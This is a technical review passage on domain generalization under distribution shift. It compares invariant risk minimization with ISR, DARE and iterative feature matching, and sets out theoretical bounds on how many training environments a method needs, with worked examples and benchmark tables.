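This works because the input can be written as x = Az_c + Bz_e, where the matrices A and B mix the hidden invariant features z_c and environmental features z_e, respectively. The average positive example in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The first term is the same in every environment, so the averages differ only through the environmental features. Projecting x onto a direction at right angles to every column of B removes those features and leaves a weighted sum of the invariant ones.

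The means of E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments to detect all the environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem gives the same number for IRM, but ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances. In the earlier counterexample with three environments and unequal noise, IRM selected a false feature. ISR-Mean solves this example because the differences between the means still span both environmental directions. Each step of ISR-Mean is either a direct calculation or a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution.

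ISR-Mean fails in much the same way as IRM when there are too few environments. In the earlier example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), the sum of the two environmental features has the same mean in both environments, so ISR-Mean cannot distinguish it from the invariant feature by comparing means.

On Example 3 of the linear unit tests, which has five environmental features, ISR-Mean matched the oracle with six or more environments, as the theory predicts. IRM and ERM needed more environments.

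### Comparing covariances

ISR-Cov, the second algorithm, replaces the averages with covariance matrices. Among positive examples, the covariance of x in environment e is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. Subtracting one environment's matrix from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ. ISR-Cov trains its classifier on the directions in which this difference is zero, because they contain only invariant features. Two environments are enough if their environmental variances differ, even if their environmental means are identical.

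A small example shows the calculation. Let there be one invariant feature, with mean and variance 1, and two environmental features. The learner observes three mixtures:

x₁ = z_c + z_e1 + z_e2,  x₂ = z_e1,  x₃ = z_e2.

The environmental variance is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The table gives the variances and covariances among positive examples.

| Quantity | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
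|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x₁ | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Variance of x₂, and of x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance of x₁ with x₂, and with x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance of x₂ with x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the last column, the variance of a weighted sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ changes between the environments by

(a₁ + a₂)² + (a₁ + a₃)².

This is zero only if a₂ and a₃ both equal −a₁. The only stable feature is therefore x₁ − x₂ − x₃, which is z_c. A classifier trained on it has an error of 15.9% in every environment.

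IRM cannot solve this problem with the same two environments. If the environmental means are (3, 1) and (1, 3), its constraint allows a predictor with training errors of 3.1% and 0.7%. These errors rise to 78% and 95% when the means reverse.

ISR-Cov works less well when the environmental variances are close. If the second variance is 1.05 instead of 2, the variance of (x₂ − x₃)/√2, a purely environmental feature, changes by only 0.05 between environments. With 1,000 positive examples per environment, the standard error of that change is about 0.065, so the algorithm could easily misclassify this feature as invariant. To reduce the problem, Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation for many pairs of environments and take a kind of average of the resulting subspaces.

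More data will not help if the model itself is wrong. ISR-Cov treats an environmental feature as invariant if only its mean changes between environments. If a new camera adds noise to the whole picture, the animal's features change too, and ISR-Cov may discard them. ISR-Mean keeps environmental features that change only in variance and discards invariant ones whose mean shifts.

### ISR on trained networks

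Real images are not linear mixtures of hidden features, so Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the features of networks they had already trained, replacing only the last layer. They used Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the misleading cue) and MultiNLI (natural language inference, where negation words suggest a contradiction). The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes Group DRO for comparison, which trains the whole network.

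| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then ISR-Mean | ERM, then ISR-Cov | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Both versions of ISR improved on ERM, but Group DRO did better on all three datasets. Applying ISR to the networks trained with Group DRO changed their worst-group accuracy by less than three points. ISR needs less computation and less labelling, though. When only 10% of the Waterbirds training images had environment labels, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4%.

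These tests provide little evidence of how many environments ISR needs. Each dataset has two environments, defined by the misleading cue (the background, the person's gender or the presence of a negation). With only two, the averages for one class differ in a single direction, so the theory behind ISR-Mean covers only one environmental dimension.

ISR-Cov's advantage also depends on which network supplies the features. On Waterbirds, with features from a pretrained CLIP model, an ordinary linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

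### Using more than two classes

In the original Gaussian model, the environmental means of the two classes are mirror images, so the second class adds no information about which features vary. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, drop this symmetry and allow k classes, each with its own mean in each environment. ISR-Multiclass finds the directions in which each class's mean varies and then combines them. Each class can contribute E − 1 directions, so the method can succeed once

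k(E − 1) ≥ d_e,

which requires d_e/k + 1 environments, rounded up. With 100 environmental dimensions and ten classes, 11 environments could be enough, compared with 101 for ISR-Mean.

This works only if the classes vary in different ways, which the paper's stated condition does not guarantee. The condition requires the class means to span as many dimensions as possible, but the differences between environments are what matter. Suppose there are two environmental features and two classes. One class has means (1, 0) and (2, 0) in the two environments, and the other has means (0, 1) and (1, 1). The four means span the plane, as required, but both classes have moved by (1, 0), so the second feature looks invariant. A camera that brightens every picture equally would cause the same problem, and adding classes would not help.

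In simulations with five environmental features, ISR-Multiclass reached the lowest possible error with about three environments when there were three classes, and with two when there were more than five. The researchers drew the means at random for each class and environment, which made it very likely that the classes varied in different ways.

They also tested the method on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit usually has its own colour in training but a random colour in testing. The table shows each method's average accuracy over all 100 digit-colour combinations and over its ten worst combinations.

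| Method | All combinations | Ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% | 2.4% |
| ERM, then ISR-Multiclass | 78.5% | 39.6% |
| IRM | 73.9% | 25.7% |
| IRM, then ISR-Multiclass | 82.0% | 45.4% |

IRM did better than ERM here, and ISR improved both. But a network trained without the misleading colours reaches 99%, so none of these methods came close to removing the problem. The 2023 paper also includes a regression version of ISR, which needs d_e + 1 environments. In simulated regressions with fewer environments, this version had a lower error than ERM, while IRMv1 had a higher one. The paper extends ISR but is not an independent test of it, because all four inventors of the original method worked on the paper.

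### Matching features in rounds

In Chen and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model, the covariance of the environmental features in each environment is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and a random matrix, G_eG_eᵀ, where the entries of G_e are independent standard Gaussians. An adversary could choose the arbitrary matrix, within a size limit, but the random matrix makes it unlikely that the environments coincide in many directions at once.

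Their algorithm, *iterative feature matching*, divides the training environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round it looks for projections of the features whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment of the group, and keeps the projection with the most dimensions. The next round does the same to the features that were kept, using a new group, until only d_c dimensions are left. The algorithm then trains a classifier on those dimensions with ERM.

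A rough count of equations shows why a few environments per round can be enough. Suppose d_e = 64. A projection onto 32 environmental dimensions has 32 × 32 = 1,024 free parameters. Its covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, so each environment after the first adds 528 equations. Two more environments add 1,056, which is more than the parameters can generally satisfy. Three environments should therefore leave at most 31 environmental dimensions. Repeating the argument gives at most 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, so six rounds would take 18 environments in total, whereas IRM would need at least 65.

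Starting with large projections is important. A single direction in 64 dimensions has 63 free parameters but must satisfy only one equation per additional environment, so ruling out every false direction at once would take more than 60 environments. After a few rounds, the remaining space is small enough for a handful of environments to rule out all the false directions left. Each round needs new environments because the previous projection was chosen to match the old ones.

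Chen and colleagues proved that about log d_e rounds are enough, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially as d_e grows. They also describe the total number of environments as logarithmic, but their proof allows the size of each group to grow with log d_e, so the guaranteed total is closer to (log d_e)².

As few as two environments can be enough under this model. In an appendix, the same paper gives a method, much like ISR-Cov, that subtracts the covariances of two environments and recovers the invariant predictor exactly. The researchers call it "extremely brittle" because it relies on the details of the model. They prefer feature matching because it resembles methods that people already use with neural networks.

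In a simulation with three invariant and 32 environmental dimensions, iterative feature matching had higher test accuracy than the other methods given the same number of environments. It also outperformed CORAL, an older method that matches feature means and covariances while training the classifier.

The pure algorithm was not usable on the digits with added noise pixels. Its matching stage ignores how well the features predict the label, so the researchers expected it to discard useful information. They tested variants of CORAL instead, using a three-layer network on which ERM and IRM had scored 56%. Matching features at the last layer gave 65.2%. Matching them at every layer gave 77.9% when each layer used all 12 environments, and 75.5% when each used a separate group. Most of this gain disappeared when all the layers had the same width, so reducing the dimension step by step seems to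 matter in networks too.

### Why the extra variation does not help IRM or ERM

The random covariances help feature matching, but not IRM. As described earlier, when E is at most d_e, some purely environmental feature u·z_e can still have a variance equal to its mean in every environment:

uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e.

Chen and colleagues' proof of this is geometric. For each environment, the vectors u that satisfy the equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. With two environmental features and two environments, these are two ellipses that cross at the origin because the means point in different directions. Two closed curves that cross once must cross again, and the second crossing is a false feature that satisfies IRM's constraint. In higher dimensions, d_e ellipsoids likewise share a second point. Changing the covariances reshapes the ellipsoids and moves this point but can't remove it.

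ERM pools the data, so differences in covariance affect it only by changing how noisy the features are overall. Chen and colleagues' result for ERM, described earlier, assumes high training accuracy, so it is less general than their result for IRM.

### Adjusting features instead of discarding them

IRM, ISR and feature matching all aim to remove whatever varies between environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that this is often too cautious. Suppose one hospital records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. No single rule based on the reading works well in both, so IRM would have to discard the reading. But if the hospitals have similar patients, standardising the readings within each hospital would make one rule work for both.

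Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) applies this idea to many features at once. It first *whitens* the features in each environment, rescaling and rotating them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then trains one linear classifier on the adjusted data from all the environments, with a constraint that the average input of each environment has no effect on the prediction. This training problem is convex. In a new environment the right adjustment is unknown, so DARE uses an average of the adjustments from the training environments. Because of the constraint, it does not need the new environment's average input.

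The theory behind DARE uses a different model from the Gaussian one. Each environment has its own hidden mean and its own linear map from hidden features to observed ones, but the hidden features have the same relation to the label everywhere. For linear regression in this model, DARE recovers the true weights in all directions except those in which the hidden means varied during training. The solution is minimax over new environments that can change freely in the directions that varied in training, but only moderately in the others.

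### Does DARE's error fall gradually?

If the hidden means vary in m directions, DARE removes all of them once it has seen m environments in general position. ISR-Mean needs one more environment because it removes only the differences between the means, while DARE removes the means themselves. Rosenfeld and colleagues also wanted to show that the error falls before E reaches m. Their bound depends on the *effective rank*, which is the total variance of the hidden means divided by the variance in the most variable direction. If ten directions have variance 1 and 90 have variance 0.01, the rank is 100 but the effective rank is 10.9. Once E passes the effective rank, the training environments should have covered most of the large variation. The theorem bounds the extra risk relative to the invariant predictor by a quantity proportional to 1/√E.

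However, the proof does not show a gradual fall. It measures the error by the largest difference between the projection DARE uses and the correct one. This difference is exactly 1 while any environmental direction remains and 0 once none do, so the bound can't become small before E reaches m. The bound also multiplies 1/√E by a factor that is large when some directions vary little. In the example above, the bound is still at least 33 with 99 environments, ignoring an unspecified constant.

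A direct calculation for linear regression shows that the average risk can nevertheless change gradually. Suppose the hidden means vary equally in all m directions, and let w² be the sum of the squared true weights in those directions. In the test environment, the hidden mean is zero and the spread of the environmental features is 1 + δ times DARE's guess. Each training environment removes one random direction, so the average difference in risk between DARE and the invariant predictor is

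(1 − E/m) · (δ² − 1) · w²,  for E up to m.

If the spread is three times the guess (δ = 2), DARE's extra risk is 1.5w² when E is half of m, and it falls steadily to zero as E reaches m. If the spread is only 1.5 times the guess (δ = 0.5), DARE has lower risk than the invariant predictor. Each new environment then makes DARE discard another useful feature, which reduces its advantage. This supports the argument that discarding everything that varies is too cautious when the shift is mild.

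DARE's worst-case risk, however, is unbounded if δ can be arbitrarily large and DARE has not removed every environmental direction, so the threshold is again m.

DARE also offers little protection against the reversals that IRM is meant to handle. In the original Gaussian model with equally common classes, the features average zero in every environment, so DARE's constraint removes nothing. Reversing an environmental feature's relation to the label leaves that feature's mean and variance unchanged, so whitening, which does not use labels, cannot correct the reversal.

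### Training only the last layer

DARE needs features that are already close to a linear function of the hidden ones. To test whether ordinary training provides them, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then "cheated" by training a new linear classifier on all the domains, including separate examples from the test domain. Its accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy of training the whole network on all the domains, but was about five points lower on a few domains. The same approach did not work well on features from before the ERM training, so the ERM training must have contributed.

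The experiment shows that a good linear classifier usually exists on top of ERM's features. It used labelled examples from the test domain to determine which features to trust, so it does not show that a learner could find this classifier from the training domains alone.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers then trained only linear classifiers on the frozen features, without using test-domain data. "Reweighted ERM" gives examples from larger domains less weight. The table shows the average accuracy over the left-out domains, with the lowest accuracy for any domain in brackets.

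| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 66.0% (52.1%) | 67.0% (52.5%) | 67.0% (53.2%) | 69.2% (55.4%) |
| PACS | 83.9% (74.9%) | 84.0% (76.5%) | 84.1% (76.4%) | 84.9% (76.7%) |
| VLCS | 77.9% (66.1%) | 78.1% (65.5%) | 77.6% (64.9%) | 77.7% (62.5%) |
| DomainNet | 40.1% (12.6%) | 41.9% (12.3%) | 42.0% (12.4%) | 42.4% (13.1%) |

DARE had the highest average on three of the four datasets, but on VLCS its lowest accuracy was 3.6 points below ERM's. These benchmarks have only three to five training domains, so they cannot show how DARE's error depends on E.

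IRM did much better here than when researchers trained whole networks with it. It was slightly ahead of ERM on average on three datasets, including OfficeHome and DomainNet, where it was far behind in the full-network comparison above. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM either learns worse features or is harder to optimise in a deep network. But reweighted ERM, which gives each domain equal weight as IRM does, did about as well as IRM on every dataset. IRM's small lead over ordinary ERM may therefore come from this weighting and not from the invariance penalty.

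## How many training environments does any method need?

The thresholds so far come from particular models of the data, usually the Gaussian one. Without such a model, the number of training environments needed depends on where the test environments come from. A finite number can guarantee low error in most new environments if they are drawn at random from the same source as the training environments, but if an adversary chooses them, no number is enough without further assumptions.

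### Random test environments

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study environments drawn at random. A learner sees n training environments and picks a classifier from a fixed class. The learner succeeds if the classifier's error is at most τ in all but a small share of new environments. The only assumption is that some classifier in the class has an error slightly below τ − α in every environment, where α is a margin.

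The number of training environments that any method needs depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, D, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the class of classifiers shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every split of the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α in every environment of one group and above τ in every environment of the other. A classifier's low error in some environments of such a set therefore does not show whether its error is low in the rest.

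The upper bound applies to *min-max training*, which picks the classifier with the smallest maximum error over the training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments where its error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(D · log²n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen classifier does well in every training environment. If a classifier fails in a share γ of all environments, the probability that it does well in n randomly drawn environments is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. D limits how many substantially different classifiers could do well in all n by chance.

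The lower bound is nearly the same. No learner can guarantee a share below a constant times (D + log(1/δ))/n. The proof uses rare environments that each come in two versions with conflicting labels. A learner that has not seen one of these environments can only guess its version. The bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold than τ and may require adding a few environments to the family, so it doesn't hold for every family.

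Both bounds limit the share of environments in which a classifier performs badly, which is also what quantile risk minimisation targets. They do not limit the worst-case error across environments, because a classifier could meet the guarantee and still misclassify every example in a rare environment.

### Calculating the dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao give an example with only two classifiers. Classifier A has an error of 0.3 in every environment. Classifier B has an error of 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the other half.

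Let τ = 0.4 and α = 0.05. In an environment where B does badly, A's error is below 0.35 and B's is above 0.4, so the class shatters that single environment. Shattering two environments would take four classifiers, one for each combination of good and bad results, and the class has only two, so D is 1. At τ = 0.5, neither classifier's error ever exceeds the threshold, so D is 0 and the learner needs no data.

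Min-max training picks A if B fails in at least one training environment. With five random environments, the probability that B fails in none of them is 1/32, or about 3%. ERM compares average errors, and B's long-run average of 0.25 is lower than A's 0.3. ERM picks B at least 50% of the time with five environments, 75% with 20 and 97% with 100. Adding environments therefore lowers ERM's average error here but makes it more likely to pick B, which has the higher maximum error.

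The dimension can also be estimated for linear classifiers in the Gaussian model. Suppose there are d_e environments, each with a mean of √d_e in a different environmental feature and zero in the others, and all variances are 1. A classifier that weights each environmental feature by +1 or −1 has an error of 16% in environments where the weight on that environment's feature has the right sign, and 84% where it has the wrong sign. Every combination of signs is possible, so D is at least d_e for τ = 0.3 and α = 0.05.

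D cannot be much larger than this unless there are many invariant features. Dwork, Hu and Shao proved that D is at most proportional to V · log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept, V is one more than the number of features. The number of environments required by the guarantee for min-max training therefore grows linearly with d_e, as IRM's threshold does. Methods that compare covariances can still succeed with two environments, because they use Gaussian structure that this theory does not assume.

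A method needs fewer training environments when the environments are similar. D is at most m if every environment is close to one of m reference environments, meaning that good classifiers have nearly the same error in both. For example, a mild covariate shift might keep each input's frequency between 0.9 and 1.11 times its frequency in a reference environment. A classifier's errors in any two such environments then differ by a factor of at most 1.23.

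With five training environments, the upper bound is too weak to be useful. Even with D = 1, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, it allows a share of bad environments above 100%. The proof of the lower bound shows that no learner with five environments can guarantee a share below 12.5% for every family with D = 10. Testing a finished classifier on five fresh environments also provides only weak evidence. A classifier that passes in all five could still fail in up to 45% of environments, at 95% confidence.

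### Can more examples replace more environments?

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a rule for how many examples ERM needs from each environment to bring its average excess error down to ε. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best classifier for each environment. With E environments, the number of examples in each has to exceed a/E + b, where a and b depend on ε and the class of classifiers. With Zheng's illustrative constants and ε = 0.1, ERM needs about 234 examples per environment for five environments and 59 for a hundred.

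However, the proof wrongly assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment. The pooled classifier can never do better than the separate ones, and it may do much worse. Suppose two environments have the same inputs but opposite labels. Any single classifier gets half of the examples wrong, while separate classifiers make no mistakes. The excess error stays at 50% for any N, although Zheng's bound falls to zero.

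Zheng's bound on average error in new environments relies on the same step. It also includes a term for the distance between training and test distributions, which more examples do not remove. The paper has no experiments, so the proposed rule has neither a valid proof nor empirical support.

The learner in *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) repeatedly picks a training environment at random, draws a small batch of examples from it, and records which classifiers do badly on the batch. It then returns the classifier with the fewest bad batches. For fixed error margins, the total number of labelled examples it needs depends on V but not on the number of environments, whereas the 2025 analysis of min-max training used roughly V examples from every environment.

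The number of environments still has to grow with D, however many examples each one provides. The saving also weakens the guarantee, because the learner may return a classifier that fails in a share γ of the training environments, and γ is added to the share of new environments where it may fail.

Tsibulsky and colleagues' theorem also requires enough environments and enough examples in each. The sufficient number of examples per environment does not fall as the required number of environments rises, and it can rise slightly because the error estimates for all the environments must be accurate at once.

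*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a related experiment on PACS, Office-Home and a set of digit images. The researchers trained a network on one, two or three domains, and then on six that they made by mixing the feature statistics of pairs. The gap between test error in the target domain and average training error usually shrank as they added domains. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the results fluctuated, and clip art in Office-Home, where the number of domains had little effect. A shrinking gap is weak evidence of lower test error, since it can also result from higher training error.

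### Test environments chosen by an adversary

If all the training environments are identical, adding more of them teaches the learner nothing, and an adversary can choose a completely different test environment. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore set a relative goal. They exclude every classifier whose error exceeds a threshold β in at least one training environment. In any test environment, the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the worst remaining classifier.

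This guarantee bounds the worst-case error over all possible test environments, but the bound may be very high. In the earlier Gaussian example with two environments, the optimal invariant predictor had an error of 15.9%, so β must be at least that high to keep it. Any such β also keeps IRM's false solution, which has a training error of 0.13%. When the environmental means reverse, the false solution's error is 99%, and the guarantee allows the learner to have an error that high. Adding environments helps only if the misleading classifiers have an error above β in at least one of the new ones.

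The lower bounds count labelled examples, not environments. Suppose some classifier has an error of at most α, which here is an error level and not a margin, in all E training environments. In the worst case, the learner needs about

β/(β − α)² · E · (V + log(1/δ))

examples in total, ignoring constants. An upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses one good classifier and E groups of bad ones. Each group looks as good as the good classifier in every training environment except one, where its error is just above β. In the test environment, the good classifier makes no mistakes and each bad one is wrong half the time. The learner has to collect enough data in every environment to eliminate the group that fails there.

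The same construction also shows that an adversarial problem can require many environments even when the class of classifiers is simple. If any one of the E environments is missing, no method can use the remaining data to distinguish one group of bad classifiers from the good one. With E = 1,000 and two bad classifiers per group, the class has only 2,001 members and a VC dimension of at most 10, yet all 1,000 environments are necessary to identify the good classifier.

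The learner needs fewer examples if it may also compete with classifiers that fail in a share γ of the training environments. The factor E in the formula then becomes 1/γ. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2, V = 10 and 100 environments, setting γ = 5% reduces the main term from 20,000 examples to 4,000.

This relaxation is risky with five environments. A tolerance of 5% allows no failures, and the smallest tolerance that has any effect is 20%, which allows one. The learner could then ignore the only environment where a misleading cue stops predicting the label.

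A few labelled examples from the test environment do not reduce the worst-case requirement either. The bound holds until there are about (V + log(1/δ))/ε² such examples, roughly enough to learn from the test environment alone. For V = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,200 examples, again ignoring constants.

### An adversary that only reweights environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, limit the adversary but let the game continue for T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, and the adversary then assigns weights to a fixed set of environments. The learner's loss is the weighted sum of its risks in them. It sees the result and may retrain before the next round. The weights always add up to 1, and there are two versions of the game:

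- In *interpolation*, no weight is negative, so each test environment is a mixture of the given ones.
- In *extrapolation*, weights may be negative down to a fixed limit, which lets the adversary go beyond the mixtures.

The measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. For interpolation with strongly convex losses, such as squared error in a typical linear model, the adversary can force regret to grow like log T. ERM, retrained each round on everything seen so far, achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

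Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex loss from another can produce a function with many local minima. If the adversary reacts to each choice, no method can guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. If the adversary fixes the sequence in advance, total regret over T rounds must grow at least like √T. ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves that rate, but only if it can solve the resulting optimisation problems. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that making average regret fall to zero is NP-hard in this version.

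These results are consistent with the cases where IRM beats ERM. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of the two training environments. If the mixture weights can go as low as −0.5, the range widens only to 75% to 95%. Reaching the usual test environment, where colour is correct 10% of the time, would take weights of 8 and −7.

Even with an adversary that used such extreme weights, the online game would differ from the usual test of IRM. In the online game, ERM can learn from the first reversed environment before the next one arrives, and a single large loss has little effect on its average regret over many rounds. IRM's advantage appears in the first reversed environment, before the learner has any data from it. The optimality result also covers the worst sequence of losses without assuming that any feature is invariant, so a method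 that makes this assumption can do better when it is true.

The game therefore bounds average performance over the worst sequence of rounds, not the error in the worst environment. With five training environments, this bound supports using ERM if future environments will be mixtures of those five and the model can be retrained regularly. It does not limit the error the first time a cue reverses. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting may be a poor model of truly new environments.

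### What invariance can identify

A method that relies on invariance also needs environments that expose the misleading features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) examines this requirement for observed variables. As in invariant causal prediction, a set of these variables is invariant if the target Y has the same distribution given that set in every environment. The environments must not change how Y depends on its direct causes.

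The set of direct causes is then always invariant, but it is usually not the only invariant set. Adding any variable that Y does not affect, directly or indirectly, keeps the set invariant, because that variable adds no information about Y once the direct causes are known.

The table shows how the invariant sets depend on what differs between environments in a chain where Z causes X₁, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, ignoring coincidental cancellations.

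| What changes between environments | Invariant sets | Smallest set | Best predictors of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| How X₁ and X₂ arise | {X₁}, {X₁, Z} | {X₁} | X₁ |
| Only how X₁ arises | {X₁}, {X₁, Z}, {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₂, Z} | {X₁} | X₁ and X₂ |
| Only how X₂ arises | the empty set, {Z}, {X₁}, {X₁, Z} | the empty set | X₁ |

Patel proved that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and no effect of Y, if the environments differ enough. For each set that lacks a direct cause or contains an effect, some difference between environments must show that the set is not invariant. The direct causes are then the unique smallest invariant set.

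The two methods depend on different conditions. A search for the smallest set fails if the environments never disturb the causes, as in the last row. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest risk, so it fails if the environments never disturb the effects, as in the middle row. In that case it uses X₂, and its error may rise sharply in a new environment where X₂ is generated differently.

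The smallest set is not always the best choice for prediction. In the Gaussian model, the label generates both groups of features, so none of the features cause it. If the class proportions are the same in every environment, the smallest invariant set is empty, even though the invariant features are useful and safe. Patel's criterion can also be too strict. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the noise in Y varies between environments, so the full distribution of Y given its cause changes. Patel's test would reject that cause, whereas IRM accepts it because the average of Y given that cause stays the same.

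This theory is about identification and does not bound average or worst-case error. It implies that two environments can be enough if one of them disturbs every relevant variable, and that five are too few if none of them disturbs a misleading effect.

Even five suitable environments may not be enough with limited data. Patel simulated problems with five environments, 1,000 variables and four direct causes. With 2,000 examples, a search for the smallest invariant set found exactly the four direct causes in 38% of runs. Keeping only the variables common to all the accepted sets selected no false causes but found only 41% of the true ones. A linear version of IRMv1 selected four variables, none of them causes.

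Larger differences between environments do not necessarily make the search easier, because they also reduce the overlap between environments. In an experiment with ten variables, one standard method designed to reject the true causes in 5% of runs rejected them in 97% to 100%. The test that Patel adopted instead still rejected them in 6% to 9% of runs.
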